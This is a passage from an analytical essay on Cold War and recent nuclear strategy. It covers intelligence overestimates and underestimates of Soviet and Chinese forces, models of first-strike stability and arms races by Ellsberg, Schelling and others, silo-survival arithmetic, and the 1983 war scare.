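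McNamara was also announcing a light missile defense against China that day, while warning against a race to build heavy defenses, which he thought would provoke a Soviet reaction. Saying that both sides had overbuilt through ignorance helped his argument against that race. This is no reason to think his account false, but he was explaining his own decisions as secretary, and he had also complained of pressure to buy weapons for other reasons.

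### The bomber gap and the missile gap

The best-known American intelligence mistakes of the Cold War were overestimates. In 1955 the Soviets flew new long-range bombers over Moscow, apparently sending some of the same aircraft past more than once. A 1956 American estimate allowed for about 800 Soviet heavy bombers by 1960. The Soviets had fewer than 200 in 1960, and in 1965 McNamara still put the number at only about 200, including some used as tankers.

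In early 1960 the official estimate projected that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by the middle of 1961. In January 1961 Eisenhower told Congress, as quoted in Weapons and Warfare, that the bomber gap "was always a fiction" and that the missile gap showed every sign of being the same. That September, after reviewing satellite photographs, the agencies cut the figure for existing launchers to between 10 and 25. Later evidence suggests that the true number was about four.

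John Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap, and closing it was Robert McNamara's first task. In WGBH's public television interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara recalled that the Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had produced different estimates, and that someone had leaked the Air Force's higher one to Congress. After three or four weeks in office, he and his deputy concluded that the gap was in America's favor. He remembered about 6,000 American strategic warheads against 300 Soviet ones. He told reporters about the finding, thinking he was off the record. They rushed to report it, and Republicans suggested holding the election again. McNamara thought the Air Force had misread limited data in good faith.

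According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, American officials and analysts fully agreed by the middle of 1946 that Soviet leaders believed conflict with the West was inevitable. They differed over what Moscow would do as a result. Matthias (2001), a former CIA estimator, describes a four-decade dispute between the civilian and military agencies over Soviet intentions, and holds that the civilians were consistently right. Matthias was on the civilian side, which is a reason to discount that judgment somewhat.

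Analysts also overestimated Soviet defenses. In the mid-1960s the Soviets were building a line of anti-aircraft missile sites across their northwestern approaches, which Americans called the Tallinn system. McNamara described in a December 1966 memorandum how the agencies disagreed over its purpose. It looked like a defense against high-flying bombers, but the United States planned to send its bombers in low. Some analysts concluded that the Soviets would not build something so useless, so it must be meant to stop missiles. McNamara decided to plan on the assumption that the Soviets would have missile defenses around their major cities by the early 1970s. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, used the same ambiguity to argue for Nike-X, as the Office of the Historian notes, until further information showed that Tallinn was weak and no great threat to American retaliation.

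### The missiles the forecasts missed

Over the same years, the forecasts of Soviet missile numbers were too low. In November 1965 the agencies expected 200 to 250 SS-11s, the smaller of the new Soviet ICBMs, by the middle of 1968. Within a year they had raised this to 320 to 400, and the SS-9 figure from 100 to 110 up to 130 to 140. McNamara told Johnson that Soviet deployment was ahead of the estimate, though still within the higher-than-expected case on which American programs were based.

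In a sense this vindicated the method, since planning above the estimate had left room for the estimate to be wrong. But the Soviet buildup differed from the extreme case of 1965, in which the Soviets would stop at 650 ICBMs and fit the big ones with multiple warheads. Instead they built about 1,500 by the middle of 1972 and left multiple warheads until later. For a separate study of defending American cities, McNamara had assumed a "much greater than expected" Soviet force of 1,550 ICBMs in 1975, built in response to a large American missile defense. The Soviets came close to that number three years early, without any large American defense to respond to.

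Wohlstetter's *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* used these errors to attack the idea that American planners habitually exaggerated. The 51 forecasts came from the defense secretary's annual statements between 1962 and 1972. The middle of the range was almost always too low, and even the top reached the actual number only 9 times, and only twice in the 11 forecasts for ICBMs. This mattered because the secretaries had said that their upper figures exceeded the highest in the intelligence estimates.

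| Soviet force | Forecasts | Middle of range as a share of the actual number | Top of range as a share of the actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 67% | 80% |
| Submarine missiles | 15 | 74% | 84% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 91% | 98% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 77% | 87% |

These percentages make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because much of each future force already existed or was under construction when the forecasters wrote. Counting only the missiles that the Soviets had not yet begun to build, Wohlstetter found that the actual increase was three times the middle forecast for ICBMs and twice the forecast for submarine missiles. The forecasts did not improve as the forecasters got better information. Wohlstetter also thought people had misremembered the missile gap. In the years when the Americans overestimated Soviet ICBMs, they also greatly underestimated the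 shorter-range missiles that the Soviets aimed at Europe, and by 1963 the two errors roughly cancelled out.

Critics, among them the political scientist Michael Nacht in *The Delicate Balance of Error* (1975), objected that counting launchers was too narrow a test. Wohlstetter's period began in 1962, just after the two major overestimates. His comparison covered bombers and missile launchers but left out missile defenses and multiple warheads, where the Pentagon feared Soviet deployments years before they occurred. The 51 forecasts were also less independent than they look, because many concerned the same missile force a year or two apart, and a single misjudgment about Soviet aims could make them all wrong.

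Despite these objections, Wohlstetter's finding holds for launcher forecasts in the 1960s. It disproves the claim, which people had made explicitly, that American estimates were invariably too high. It does much less to refute the claim that force planning rested on exaggerated threats, because in 1965 McNamara based his recommended timetable for Poseidon on the extreme case and not the published forecast. An administration could underestimate how many missiles the Soviets would build and still buy weapons to counter warheads and interceptors that did not exist.

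### Team B

Wohlstetter's articles helped persuade conservatives in Washington that the CIA was complacent. In 1976 the agency's director, George H. W. Bush, let three panels of outsiders review the evidence behind the annual estimate of Soviet strategic forces. The panels became known as Team B, though the name usually refers to the one on Soviet objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. Its members charged that CIA analysts had counted hardware, neglected what Soviet leaders wanted, and assumed those leaders shared American ideas about deterrence. They believed Moscow was seeking superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war.

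Some of the panel's forecasts were badly wrong. It thought the Soviets would probably have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had fewer than half that number. The panel also found no sign that the Soviets had deployed a way of detecting submarines without sound, and suggested that this absence might mean they had deployed one secretly. By that reasoning, no evidence could lower an estimate, and better monitoring would not help planners.

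Defenders of the outside panel answer that its real subject was Soviet thinking, and that Soviet officers did prepare to fight a nuclear war in ways that American theories of deterrence had not led analysts to expect. That is a fair point about doctrine, but the panel's weapons forecasts were still wrong because they assumed that the Soviets would carry out hostile intentions on schedule. In 1989, the CIA reviewed its own estimates from 1974 to 1986 and found that they, too, had consistently overstated how quickly the Soviets would modernize their strategic forces.

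### China's warheads

The Pentagon's annual reports to Congress on Chinese military power provide a more recent test. They gave no figure for China's nuclear warheads until 2020.

| Report | Warheads China had | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | low 200s | at least double within a decade |
| 2021 | no new figure | up to 700 by 2027, at least 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2022 | more than 400 | about 1,500 by 2035 |
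| 2023 | more than 500 | more than 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2024 | more than 600 | more than 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2025 | low 600s | more than 1,000 by 2030 |

The 2020 forecast greatly underestimated how fast China's stockpile would grow. By the Pentagon's count, it doubled in about two years. The Pentagon then more than doubled its forecast for 2030, and for a while China seemed on pace to exceed that too, adding around 100 warheads a year. But in its 2025 report, the Pentagon said production had slowed in 2024. China would now need to add some 65 to 75 warheads a year to reach 1,000 by 2030, so the later forecast may still prove right.

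Outsiders cannot properly check these forecasts, because the Pentagon supplies both the prediction and the count, and China publishes neither. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put the Chinese stockpile at 320 warheads at the start of 2020, roughly 100 above the Pentagon's figure, so some of the apparent growth up to 2022 may reflect an earlier undercount by the Pentagon. Independent analysts can overestimate the stockpile by much more than that. In 2011 a team at Georgetown University led by Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official, studied China's military tunnels and suggested that they might hide as many as 3,000 warheads.

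A worst-case estimate can arise from good data. In 2021, researchers spotted more than 300 Chinese missile silos on commercial satellite images. If every silo held a missile with three warheads, the total would be over 900 warheads. If half the silos were empty and the rest held missiles with one warhead each, it would be about 150. The images fit both cases equally well. In 2025 the Pentagon judged that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the silos, but China could still expand the force greatly or leave many silos empty as decoys.

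### Why one error costs an analyst more

Analysts risk more blame for underrating a rival than for overrating one. An analyst who underrates a rival will certainly be blamed if a catastrophe follows, and may be responsible for it. When overrating a rival leads to extra missiles and peace continues, supporters of the missiles can say that they kept the peace, and nobody can check whether it would have lasted without them.

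Suppose an analyst thinks a rival will have between 200 and 1,200 missiles, with every number in that range equally likely. The middle estimate is 700. But the analyst's superiors will assign nine times as much blame for each missile left out of the estimate as for each one wrongly included. The analyst therefore minimizes expected blame by reporting 1,100, which has a 90% chance of being high enough. A planner who mistakes this for the middle estimate and adds 50% for safety will prepare for 1,650 missiles, well above anything the analyst thought possible, because each of them has prudently allowed for the same uncertainty.

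But if blame always ran in that direction, the forecasts of the 1960s should not have been so low. Wohlstetter better explains the sequence, arguing that a public error pushes the next estimates toward the opposite error. American analysts at first expected the Soviet ICBM to appear later than it did. They discovered the mistake in secret in 1957, and the launch of Sputnik that October made it a public humiliation. They then forecast too many missiles. After the missile gap embarrassed them, they forecast too few for a decade, partly because they believed the Soviets would be content with enough missiles to destroy some American cities. The high estimates after Team B fit the same pattern, but four swings are weak evidence for a rule, and better satellites and changing Soviet policy also affected the estimates.

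A government can at least avoid adding a safety margin twice by asking analysts for their middle estimate and its range, and letting whoever is responsible for the budget decide the margin. McNamara came fairly close to this in 1965. He presented the intelligence projection and a higher-than-expected threat in separate parts of his memorandum to Johnson, called the higher threat unlikely, and estimated what preparing for it would cost.

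## How two fearful sides push each other toward attack and build-up

The security dilemma creates two feedback loops between governments that plan for the worst. Each side's fear of attack may give the other a reason to attack first in a crisis, and each side's arms purchases may give the other a reason to buy more in peacetime. Strategists and economists have built simple models of both loops, mostly to find out when fear reinforces itself and when it subsides.

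### Ellsberg's critical risk

The year before publishing the urn experiments, Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, reduced the decision to start a nuclear war to a choice between striking and waiting. A government that strikes gets the outcome of having struck first. A government that waits gets peace if the rival also waits, and the outcome of being struck first if the rival attacks. If *q* is the probability that the rival will attack, waiting is worth

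(1 − *q*) × peace + *q* × be struck first.

The government prefers to wait as long as this is better than striking first. Setting the two equal and solving for *q* gives what Ellsberg called the critical risk, the probability of being attacked above which a government would rather strike first than wait:

*q\** = (peace − strike first) / (peace − be struck first).

Suppose a government values peace at 0, striking first at −50 because of the retaliation that would follow, and being struck first at −100. The critical risk is 50/100, or 0.5, so the government waits unless it thinks an attack is more likely than not. Now suppose the rival's retaliatory force is so weak that the government values striking first at −10. The critical risk falls to 0.1. The government still prefers peace to any war, but it will now strike if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above one in ten. Ellsberg pointed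 out that any warning system occasionally produces ambiguous signals, and when the critical risk is low, one such signal could be enough to trigger a strike.

A crisis can lower the critical risk without any change in weapons. If a government is losing a limited war or facing a revolt among its allies, continued peace may be worth −30 to it. If the values assigned to war stay the same, the critical risk is 20/70, or about 0.29.

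The formula also shows how a weapon that looks useful can make war more likely. Ellsberg's example was a proposal to put American missiles in Europe that were unprotected, fixed in place and slow to fire. A well-planned Soviet attack would destroy most of them, so they would add little to what the Soviets would lose by striking first, perhaps raising it from 50 to 52. But they would do a great deal of damage if the United States fired them first, which might raise the Soviet loss from being struck first from 100 to 130. On these invented figures, the Soviet critical risk falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The missiles would also make striking first more attractive to the United States, and Soviet leaders who noticed this would have more reason to expect an attack. Submarines raise the critical risk. If they make the loss from striking first 95 out of a possible 100, the critical risk is 0.95.

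Herman Kahn, another RAND strategist, disagreed with making an American first strike look unattractive. He argued that a good first-strike option could deter the Soviets from lesser provocations, such as moves against American allies. Ellsberg rejected that policy but conceded that military goals conflict, and called the framework at most "a machine for asking useful questions". The framework takes the fear of attack as given, which leaves open where that fear comes from. The rival is making the same calculation, and its fear depends on what it expects the first side to decide.

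### When fear of fear compounds

A homeowner with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because the other might, and each knows the other is thinking the same thing. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether this reasoning could drive two calculating players into a war neither wanted. His first answer was mostly no. The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960).

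Schelling assumed that each player had a known probability, *P*, of attacking for no good reason, through irrationality, error or a taste for war that the other side had missed. In the main example, each player gets 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for being surprised, and 0 if both attack at once. A player's expected payoff is (1 − *P*) − 0.5*P* from holding back and 0.5(1 − *P*) from attacking.

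If *P* is 0.2, holding back is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4. Each player sees that the other has no reason to attack deliberately, so worrying about the other's worries adds nothing. If *P* is 0.6, holding back is worth 0.1 and attacking 0.2. The player facing that risk attacks, and the other, who can foresee this, attacks too. The players' fears have no effect on anyone's decision when *P* is below 0.5 and make war certain when it is above 0.5, so they do not gradually build on each other.

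The same pattern holds when the game has more turns, but the added risk can push players past the threshold for attacking. If a rival has a 20 percent chance of making an unreasoned attack on each turn, the total risk is 49 percent over three turns and 59 percent over four. In a long enough game, whoever moves first attacks at once.

Schelling found three ways for fear to compound gradually. First, frightened people become more likely to shoot without deciding to. Second, when members of a committee have different thresholds for attacking, greater danger produces more votes for attack. The third, which matters most for nuclear forces, is an imperfect warning system. Officers can set it to miss fewer real attacks, but then it will produce more false alarms, such as seagulls being taken for bombers. A government that fears attack makes its system more sensitive, which raises the chance that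 it will attack by mistake and gives its rival a reason to make its own system more sensitive.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each side's chance of a mistaken attack is 1 percent plus some fraction of the other side's chance. If the fraction is one half, both settle at 2 percent. If it is nine tenths, they settle at 10 percent, and if it is one or more, they never settle. Schelling's general condition for settling is that the two sides' multipliers have a product of less than one. A calm government can therefore restrain a jumpy one. If one side adds 1.5 times the other's chance and the other adds only half, they settle at 10 and 6 percent.

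Both sides would be safer if they agreed to make their warning systems less sensitive. But Schelling saw that neither could check whether the other had kept the agreement, because sensitivity depends on how long a commander would wait to be sure, which inspectors can't observe. He suggested changing the equipment instead, so that both sides had forces less suited to surprise attack and better warning systems. The richer side might even pay for the other's equipment.

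In *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (2019), the historian Benjamin Wilson traces the gradual version to Schelling's early training as an economist. According to Wilson, Schelling borrowed the mathematics from models of national income, in which spending and income push each other up until they settle. In the gradual version, each side responds to the other's current setting without foreseeing the reply. Wilson also argues that Wohlstetter and others attached the word "stability" to basing policies they had chosen years before. That is a reason to distrust the word when an official applies it to a favorite weapon, but it does not affect Ellsberg's calculation that a protected force raises a rival's critical risk, whatever the motive for buying it.

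### Putting a number on first-strike stability

Analysts soon tried to measure the danger. A secret American paper, *Stability* (1958), modeled surprise and retaliatory missile attacks to judge which proposed inspection systems would be good safeguards. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988), by a RAND team under Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general, defined first-strike stability as a condition in which neither superpower thinks the other is motivated to strike first in a crisis. Like Ellsberg, the team compared how badly a side would fare by striking with how badly it would fare by waiting and perhaps being struck.

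They found no undue instability in the forces of the time. They also found that cutting those forces would do little good by itself and could do harm, because the types of weapons and how each side based them mattered more than the totals. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, extended the method to nationwide missile defenses and concluded that these would generally erode stability, because a defense too weak to stop a full attack may still stop the few missiles the other side has left after a first strike. They thought there might be a safe level of defense that could handle an accidental launch or a third country's missiles, but the planned first phase of American defenses seemed to exceed it.

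*Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces* (Canavan, 1997), a paper from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, uses an index to measure the advantage of striking first. It counts two costs for each side, the damage that side suffers and the damage it fails to inflict. The index is the total cost of striking first divided by the total cost of striking second, so it is 1 when striking first brings no advantage and below 1 when it does. It is about 0.6 when each side has 1,000 three-warhead missiles, and about 1 when each has 1,000 single-warhead missiles.

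If each side has only 100 missiles, however, the index for three-warhead missiles also comes close to 1. Canavan attributes this to the attacker's best plan, which aims a smaller share of its warheads at missiles when it has fewer warheads to fire. By this measure deep cuts help, whereas Kent and colleagues found that cuts alone do little. The two studies covered different forces, and Canavan's left out submarines and anything else an attack could not reach. Canavan also acknowledged that the choice of index was partly arbitrary, and that another index, common in some Russian analyses, gave strongly different results.

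Paul Chrzanowski of the Livermore weapons laboratory, who had run calculations like these, thought their main lesson, that forces should be able to survive an attack, was self-evident. In *Impact of a Reduced Nuclear Weapons Stockpile on Strategic Stability* (1991), he asked instead whether enough would survive. Under the treaty then being negotiated, about 2,500 U.S. weapons would still reach their targets, assuming that the United States had not raised its alert level or launched its land-based missiles promptly. Chrzanowski roughly ranked some 6,000 Soviet targets by value, and the top 1,500 accounted for half the total. The cuts would mainly reduce U.S. insurance against an unlikely failure, such as a Soviet breakthrough in finding submarines.

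Such calculations assume that leaders would weigh the risks this way. Most of the paths to a first strike imagined in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (Davis, 1989) involve desperation and fatalism. A leader decides that total war is inevitable, or that the enemy will certainly strike first. In Ellsberg's terms, *q* has risen close to 1, so even a high critical risk gives little protection. Davis expected leaders under stress to focus on the worst case when rejecting an option and on the best case when choosing one.

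Davis developed these paths by writing short stories about how a war might start, then checked them against research on human judgment. They describe plausible mistakes, but Davis did not estimate how often leaders would make them. They also suggest a safeguard that the exchange calculations leave out, which is to keep reminding leaders that their country would not survive a nuclear war even if it struck first. A leader who believes this has much less to gain from striking first, whatever the missile counts are.

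### A simple illustration of build-up

The second loop concerns how much each side buys. In this invented illustration, each side wants *R* missiles to survive an attack. Each enemy missile can destroy *e* of its own, where *e* is usually less than one. Each side also overstates the enemy's force by a share *u*, so it sees a force of *N* as *N*(1 + *u*). To keep *R* survivors it therefore needs *R* + *e*(1 + *u*)*N* missiles. If both sides plan this way, they stop building when

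*N* = *R* / (1 − *e*(1 + *u*)).

If *R* = 100, *e* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.5, and both sides start with 100 missiles, each sees 150 enemy missiles, expects to lose 75 of its own and builds up to 175. Each then sees about 262 and builds up to 231. The increases get smaller, and each force levels off at 400 missiles.

| Enemy missiles overstated by | Force on each side if *e* = 0.5 | Force on each side if *e* = 0.25 |
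|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 133 |
| 50 percent | 400 | 160 |
| 80 percent | 1,000 | 182 |
| 100 percent | no limit | 200 |

If each side had 400 missiles, a real attack would leave 200 surviving missiles, twice what either side wanted. Accurate information would let both cut their forces in half. If they instead made their missiles half as vulnerable, they would need only 160 each without learning anything new about each other. Perfect information would then let them cut only another 27 each. Making missiles harder to destroy therefore reduces the number needed, as better information does, but it also reduces the benefit of better information. Less vulnerable missiles may cost more each, as McNamara's figures for submarines showed.

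Missiles with several warheads have the opposite effect. With the silo figures used earlier, a three-warhead missile destroys 1.35 enemy missiles on average, so no level of equal forces can satisfy both sides, even if each knows exactly what the other has.

Better information on only one side helps both, but not equally. Suppose *e* is 0.5 and only one government overstates its rival's force, by 50 percent. That government settles at 280 missiles and its well-informed rival at 240. The rival still buys 40 more missiles than it would if both were well informed, because it has to respond to the missiles the first government bought by mistake.

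The illustration exaggerates the danger of a runaway race because it assumes that every extra enemy missile is as destructive as the first. In practice, an attacker with more missiles than targets has to aim several at the same silo, and some are wasted. Schelling calculated how many missiles an attacker would need if each had an even chance of destroying its target and the defender needed 100 of its own to survive. The attacker needs just over 200 missiles against a force of 200, more than 800 against 400, and more than 2,400 against 800. By this arithmetic, a government that mistakes an equal rival for one with twice as many missiles can stop building at 400.

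Schelling argued that larger forces can be harder to disarm. A treaty with high limits may therefore be safer than one with low limits, since a side that cheated would have to hide many more missiles to gain a decisive advantage. Schelling did not think this simple calculation was much of an argument for arms races. But it does show that the two loops can work against each other, because a build-up that wastes money may also make a first strike less tempting.

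### Doubt about what the rival wants

Both sides in the illustration have the same target and would be content to stop there, but doubt about whether the other side would stop can be enough to start a race. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, modeled two governments that must decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. Almost every government in their model would prefer that neither built it, but would build it if it expected its rival to. A few would build it regardless. Each government knows how much building the weapon would hurt it financially, politically and morally, but not how much building it would hurt its rival.

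Suppose that having the weapon alone is worth 1, that lacking it while the rival has it means a loss of 100, and that a government's cost of building is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 80. Only governments with a cost below 1, or 1.25 percent of the total, would build regardless of what the rival does. But a government with a cost of 2 would now build as well, because building also removes a 1.25 percent chance of losing 100. This raises the share of builders to 2.8 percent, which frightens governments with slightly higher costs into building, and the share rises to 4.7, 7.1 and then 10 percent. It reaches 100 percent at the fourteenth step, so a chance of about one in eighty that the rival is aggressive is enough to make an arms race certain.

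A little doubt is not enough to produce this result. At every level of cost, enough governments must have costs at or below that level to frighten those with slightly higher costs into building. For any cost *c*, the chance that a rival's cost is no higher than *c* must be at least *c* divided by the loss from falling behind. If 2 percent of governments have costs near zero and nearly all the rest have costs between 40 and 80, the chain can stop almost immediately, because a government with a cost of 40 will not build in response to a 2 percent risk. Schelling's players could ignore a small risk because they knew each other's payoffs and had no range of slightly more nervous opponents to worry about.

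Baliga and Sjöström also found that the race starts only when each government is unsure what the other wants. If both know what one of them wants, their fears don't escalate into a race. This suggests that openness can help, but the governments need information about costs and motives, which a missile count reveals only indirectly.

Talk can help even when nothing enforces the promises. Every government has a reason to sound peaceful, because it wants its rival to stay unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström still found a pattern of messages that carries information. Ordinary and very aggressive governments send a friendly message, while moderately tough ones send a hostile message. If both messages are friendly, the ordinary governments hold back and the very aggressive ones build. If both are hostile, neither side builds, and if the messages differ, both build.

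Moderately tough governments are willing to send a hostile message because they most want to know what the rival will do, and the message settles that. Since they do not send friendly messages, a government that receives one is probably dealing with an ordinary rival and may be dealing with a very aggressive one, but it does not have to worry about a moderately tough one. This breaks the chain of fear. If very aggressive governments are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to nearly zero.

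This shows that talk can work, but not that it usually does. The same model has another outcome in which everyone ignores the messages, and real governments would somehow have to agree on what a hostile message meant. Baliga and Sjöström offer two historical parallels. Before the First World War, Winston Churchill proposed a pause in warship building to Germany, which rebuffed him. In 1935 Hitler agreed to limit his fleet to 35 percent of the size of Britain's, without meaning to keep the agreement. These cases fit the categories of sincere and insincere friendliness, but the economists already knew how each had turned out when they sorted them.

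In a later bargaining model, Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, found that a tougher stance by one side makes the other tougher when conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, it makes the other side more cautious. A nuclear war would do more damage than almost any other conflict, so the result gives some support to the view that a strong force makes a rival back down. But the model concerns confrontations, and a government that backs down in one may still build more missiles afterward.

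### Do rivals really react?

In all these models, each side responds to the other. Skeptics argue that governments arm mainly because of their own budgets, bureaucracies and aims, and would buy much the same weapons whatever the rival did.

American planners expected the Soviets to react. Kent's memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, recalls a study of every way to limit the damage from a Soviet attack, done for Harold Brown while Kent was still in the Air Force. The study found that the Soviets could overwhelm any such system with a larger attack, and for less money. This finding helped shift American policy toward protecting the retaliatory force, but it is evidence only of what Americans thought the Soviets could do. Poseidon is a better example of an actual reaction, since McNamara justified it by Soviet weapons that he thought might be coming.

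The case for bureaucratic causes is strong for the same years, since the Soviet threat cannot explain why the armed services' 1965 request was nearly twice what McNamara recommended. Weapons laboratories have interests too. Chrzanowski, writing from inside one, argued that some competition was good because the United States might be unable to sustain healthy modernization programs without it. Baliga and Sjöström allow for similar motives in their model, where a leader may gain from pleasing an important constituency or from the prestige of running a nuclear state.

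Aims are harder to document, but the Soviet missile buildup after Khrushchev's fall is hard to explain as a simple reaction to the American one, because it continued after the United States had stopped at 1,000 Minuteman silos. Chrzanowski expected the Soviets to keep investing in nuclear forces because these might be their only remaining claim to be a superpower. The Soviet Union broke up nine months after Chrzanowski's paper appeared, too soon to test the prediction.

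Defenders of the reaction theory can reasonably reply that, given the long lead times, the Soviet surge may have been a late response to the American orders of 1961. The Americans then responded by adding warheads instead of silos, which a count of launchers would miss. But a theory that allows for long delays, different weapons and responses to forecasts can explain almost any purchase. The Soviet record fits both accounts, and deployment dates alone are not enough to choose between them.

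The two explanations can also be true of the same race. In the illustration with *e* at 0.5 and perfect information, both sides hold 200 missiles. If one government raises its target from 100 survivors to 200, purely to satisfy its air force, it ends up with 333 missiles, and its rival, whose target has not changed, ends up with 267. A historian would trace the first government's build-up to lobbying and its rival's to fear. Inspectors could keep the rival from mistaking 333 missiles for 500, but they could not remove the first government's reason for buying them.

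## Why the fear of a first strike has lasted

A government's critical risk, the chance of attack above which it would rather strike first, depends heavily on how many of its rival's weapons would survive that first strike. For missiles in silos, analysts estimate this with a short formula. Since the 1960s, engineers have been improving the features of the attacker's weapons that the formula takes into account, which is one reason the fear keeps coming back.

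### The arithmetic of a silo

A silo is a concrete shaft under a heavy door, strong enough to withstand all but a very close nuclear explosion. The lethal radius is the greatest distance at which a given warhead still destroys it. The typical miss distance, which engineers call the circular error probable, is the radius of the circle in which half the warheads land. The chance that one warhead destroys the silo is

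1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / typical miss distance)²).

If the lethal radius equals the typical miss distance, the chance that a warhead lands within the lethal radius is 50 percent by definition. The square appears because warheads scatter over an area. When the lethal radius is twice the typical miss distance, the lethal circle has four times the area it has when the two are equal, and the chance of landing outside it is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent.

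| Lethal radius ÷ typical miss | Chance of destroying the silo with one warhead | With two | With two that each work 75 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | 29% | 22% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 61% |
| 1.2 | 63% | 86% | 72% |
| 2 | 94% | 99.6% | 91% |

The row for 1.2 describes the Soviet SS-19, which Bunn and Tsipis (1983) analyzed in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*. Its warheads could destroy a Minuteman silo if they landed within about 300 meters, and they typically missed by 250 meters. A second warhead helps less than the first because it often lands on a silo that the first has already destroyed. Better aim also cannot make up for warheads that fail. If a quarter of all warheads failed and the rest never missed, two per silo would still leave 6 percent of the silos intact, or 60 missiles out of 1,000.

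The table assumes that each warhead's errors are independent, but warheads flying the same route share errors in the map of the earth's gravity, the forecast of winds over the target and the estimated position of the silo field. In an invented example, an attack has a 75 percent chance of destroying each of 1,000 silos. If the errors are independent, it will almost always destroy between 700 and 800. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that a shared flaw makes every warhead miss, the average falls only to 675, but the attacker has a one-in-ten chance of facing all 1,000 missiles.

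Bunn and Tsipis calculated how smaller errors in the attacker's assumptions would change the 72 percent figure. If the typical miss were 10 percent larger than tests suggested, the attack would destroy 66 percent of the silos. If the silos were 20 percent harder than expected, it would destroy 68 percent. Fratricide, in which dust and debris from the first explosions wreck or deflect the warheads that follow, would alone reduce the figure to 65 percent. If all the uncertainties they considered worked against the attacker at once, the figure would be 45 percent.

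Careful planners on the two sides therefore make different estimates of how many of the defender's missiles would survive a first strike. The defender assumes that the attack will work and leave only 280, while the attacker has to assume that it will go badly and leave 550. The defender's caution can justify buying more missiles even when the attacker's caution already rules out the attack.

### From the delicate balance to the window of vulnerability

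"The Delicate Balance of Terror", Albert Wohlstetter's January 1959 article in *Foreign Affairs*, disputed the assumption, held by many people in Washington in the 1950s, that two countries with hydrogen bombs would automatically deter each other. Wohlstetter had earlier led a RAND study that found American bombers on overseas bases badly exposed to surprise attack. He argued that a retaliatory force had to survive, receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory, get through the defenses and destroy its targets. If each of those five steps works 70 percent of the time, about one weapon in six destroys its target.

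In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) rejected the view that a threat to kill ten million Russians would be enough to deter the Soviet Union. The country had lost more than twice that many people in the Second World War and recovered. In a crisis, its leaders might have to weigh ten million deaths from American retaliation against a strong chance of 150 million from an American first strike. Ellsberg turned this comparison into a formula a year later.

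The weakness in American basing was real, but satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the Soviet missile force that could have exploited it barely existed. Wohlstetter and Rowen also worked at RAND, which the Air Force largely funded. They concluded that the Air Force should keep the major role in preparing for general war and that the strategic effort should grow.

The fear returned in the autumn of 1977, when the Soviets began testing a much more accurate guidance system for missiles with multiple warheads. Simple calculations showed that 2,000 such warheads could destroy nearly 90 percent of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Americans called this the "window of vulnerability", and it became the main justification for the ten-warhead MX missile and the more accurate Trident II submarine missile.

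Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, and others worried about the choice a president would face after a Soviet strike destroyed the land-based missiles, the most accurate in the American force. The president could fire submarine missiles at Soviet cities and lose American cities in return, or give in. This fear did not depend on believing that the Soviets could disarm the United States completely, since land-based missiles made up only a quarter of American strategic forces.

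Critics considered the same attack from the Soviet point of view. Bennett (1980), in *How to Assess the Survivability of U.S. ICBMs*, calculated a full range of outcomes instead of a single estimate and concluded that the Soviets would be taking a very high risk. Fallout from an attack on the silos would also have killed millions of Americans, and Soviet leaders could not have counted on a president to treat that as a limited strike.

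In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft decided that bombers and submarines made up for much of the silos' weakness. It still recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing silos, which made those silos better targets, by Bunn and Tsipis's arithmetic. Adding a third warhead per silo in an attack on the whole Minuteman force would have used 1,000 Soviet warheads to destroy 250 American ones. Against the MX, 200 Soviet warheads could destroy 770 American ones. The United States eventually deployed 50 MX missiles.

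### What Moscow feared in 1983

The Soviets also feared a first strike. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, who then headed the KGB, told its officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. The KGB and military intelligence set up a program called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack, to watch for signs of it. Officers in Western capitals were to report signs such as lights burning late in defense ministries and unusual appeals for blood donors. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, said that his colleagues sent in alarming details they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them. Officials there then treated the reports as evidence of American preparations.

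The Soviets wrote a computer program, VRYAN, to assess the risk of an American first strike. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites it as an early case of automation in nuclear warning. A secret 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reported that the program set American strength at 100. Soviet officials reportedly considered themselves safe with a Soviet score of 60 or more, but by 1984 the score was 45.

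From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO practiced its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. NATO was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which the Soviets feared could hit command posts near Moscow in about ten minutes. During the exercise, some Soviet aircraft in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert.

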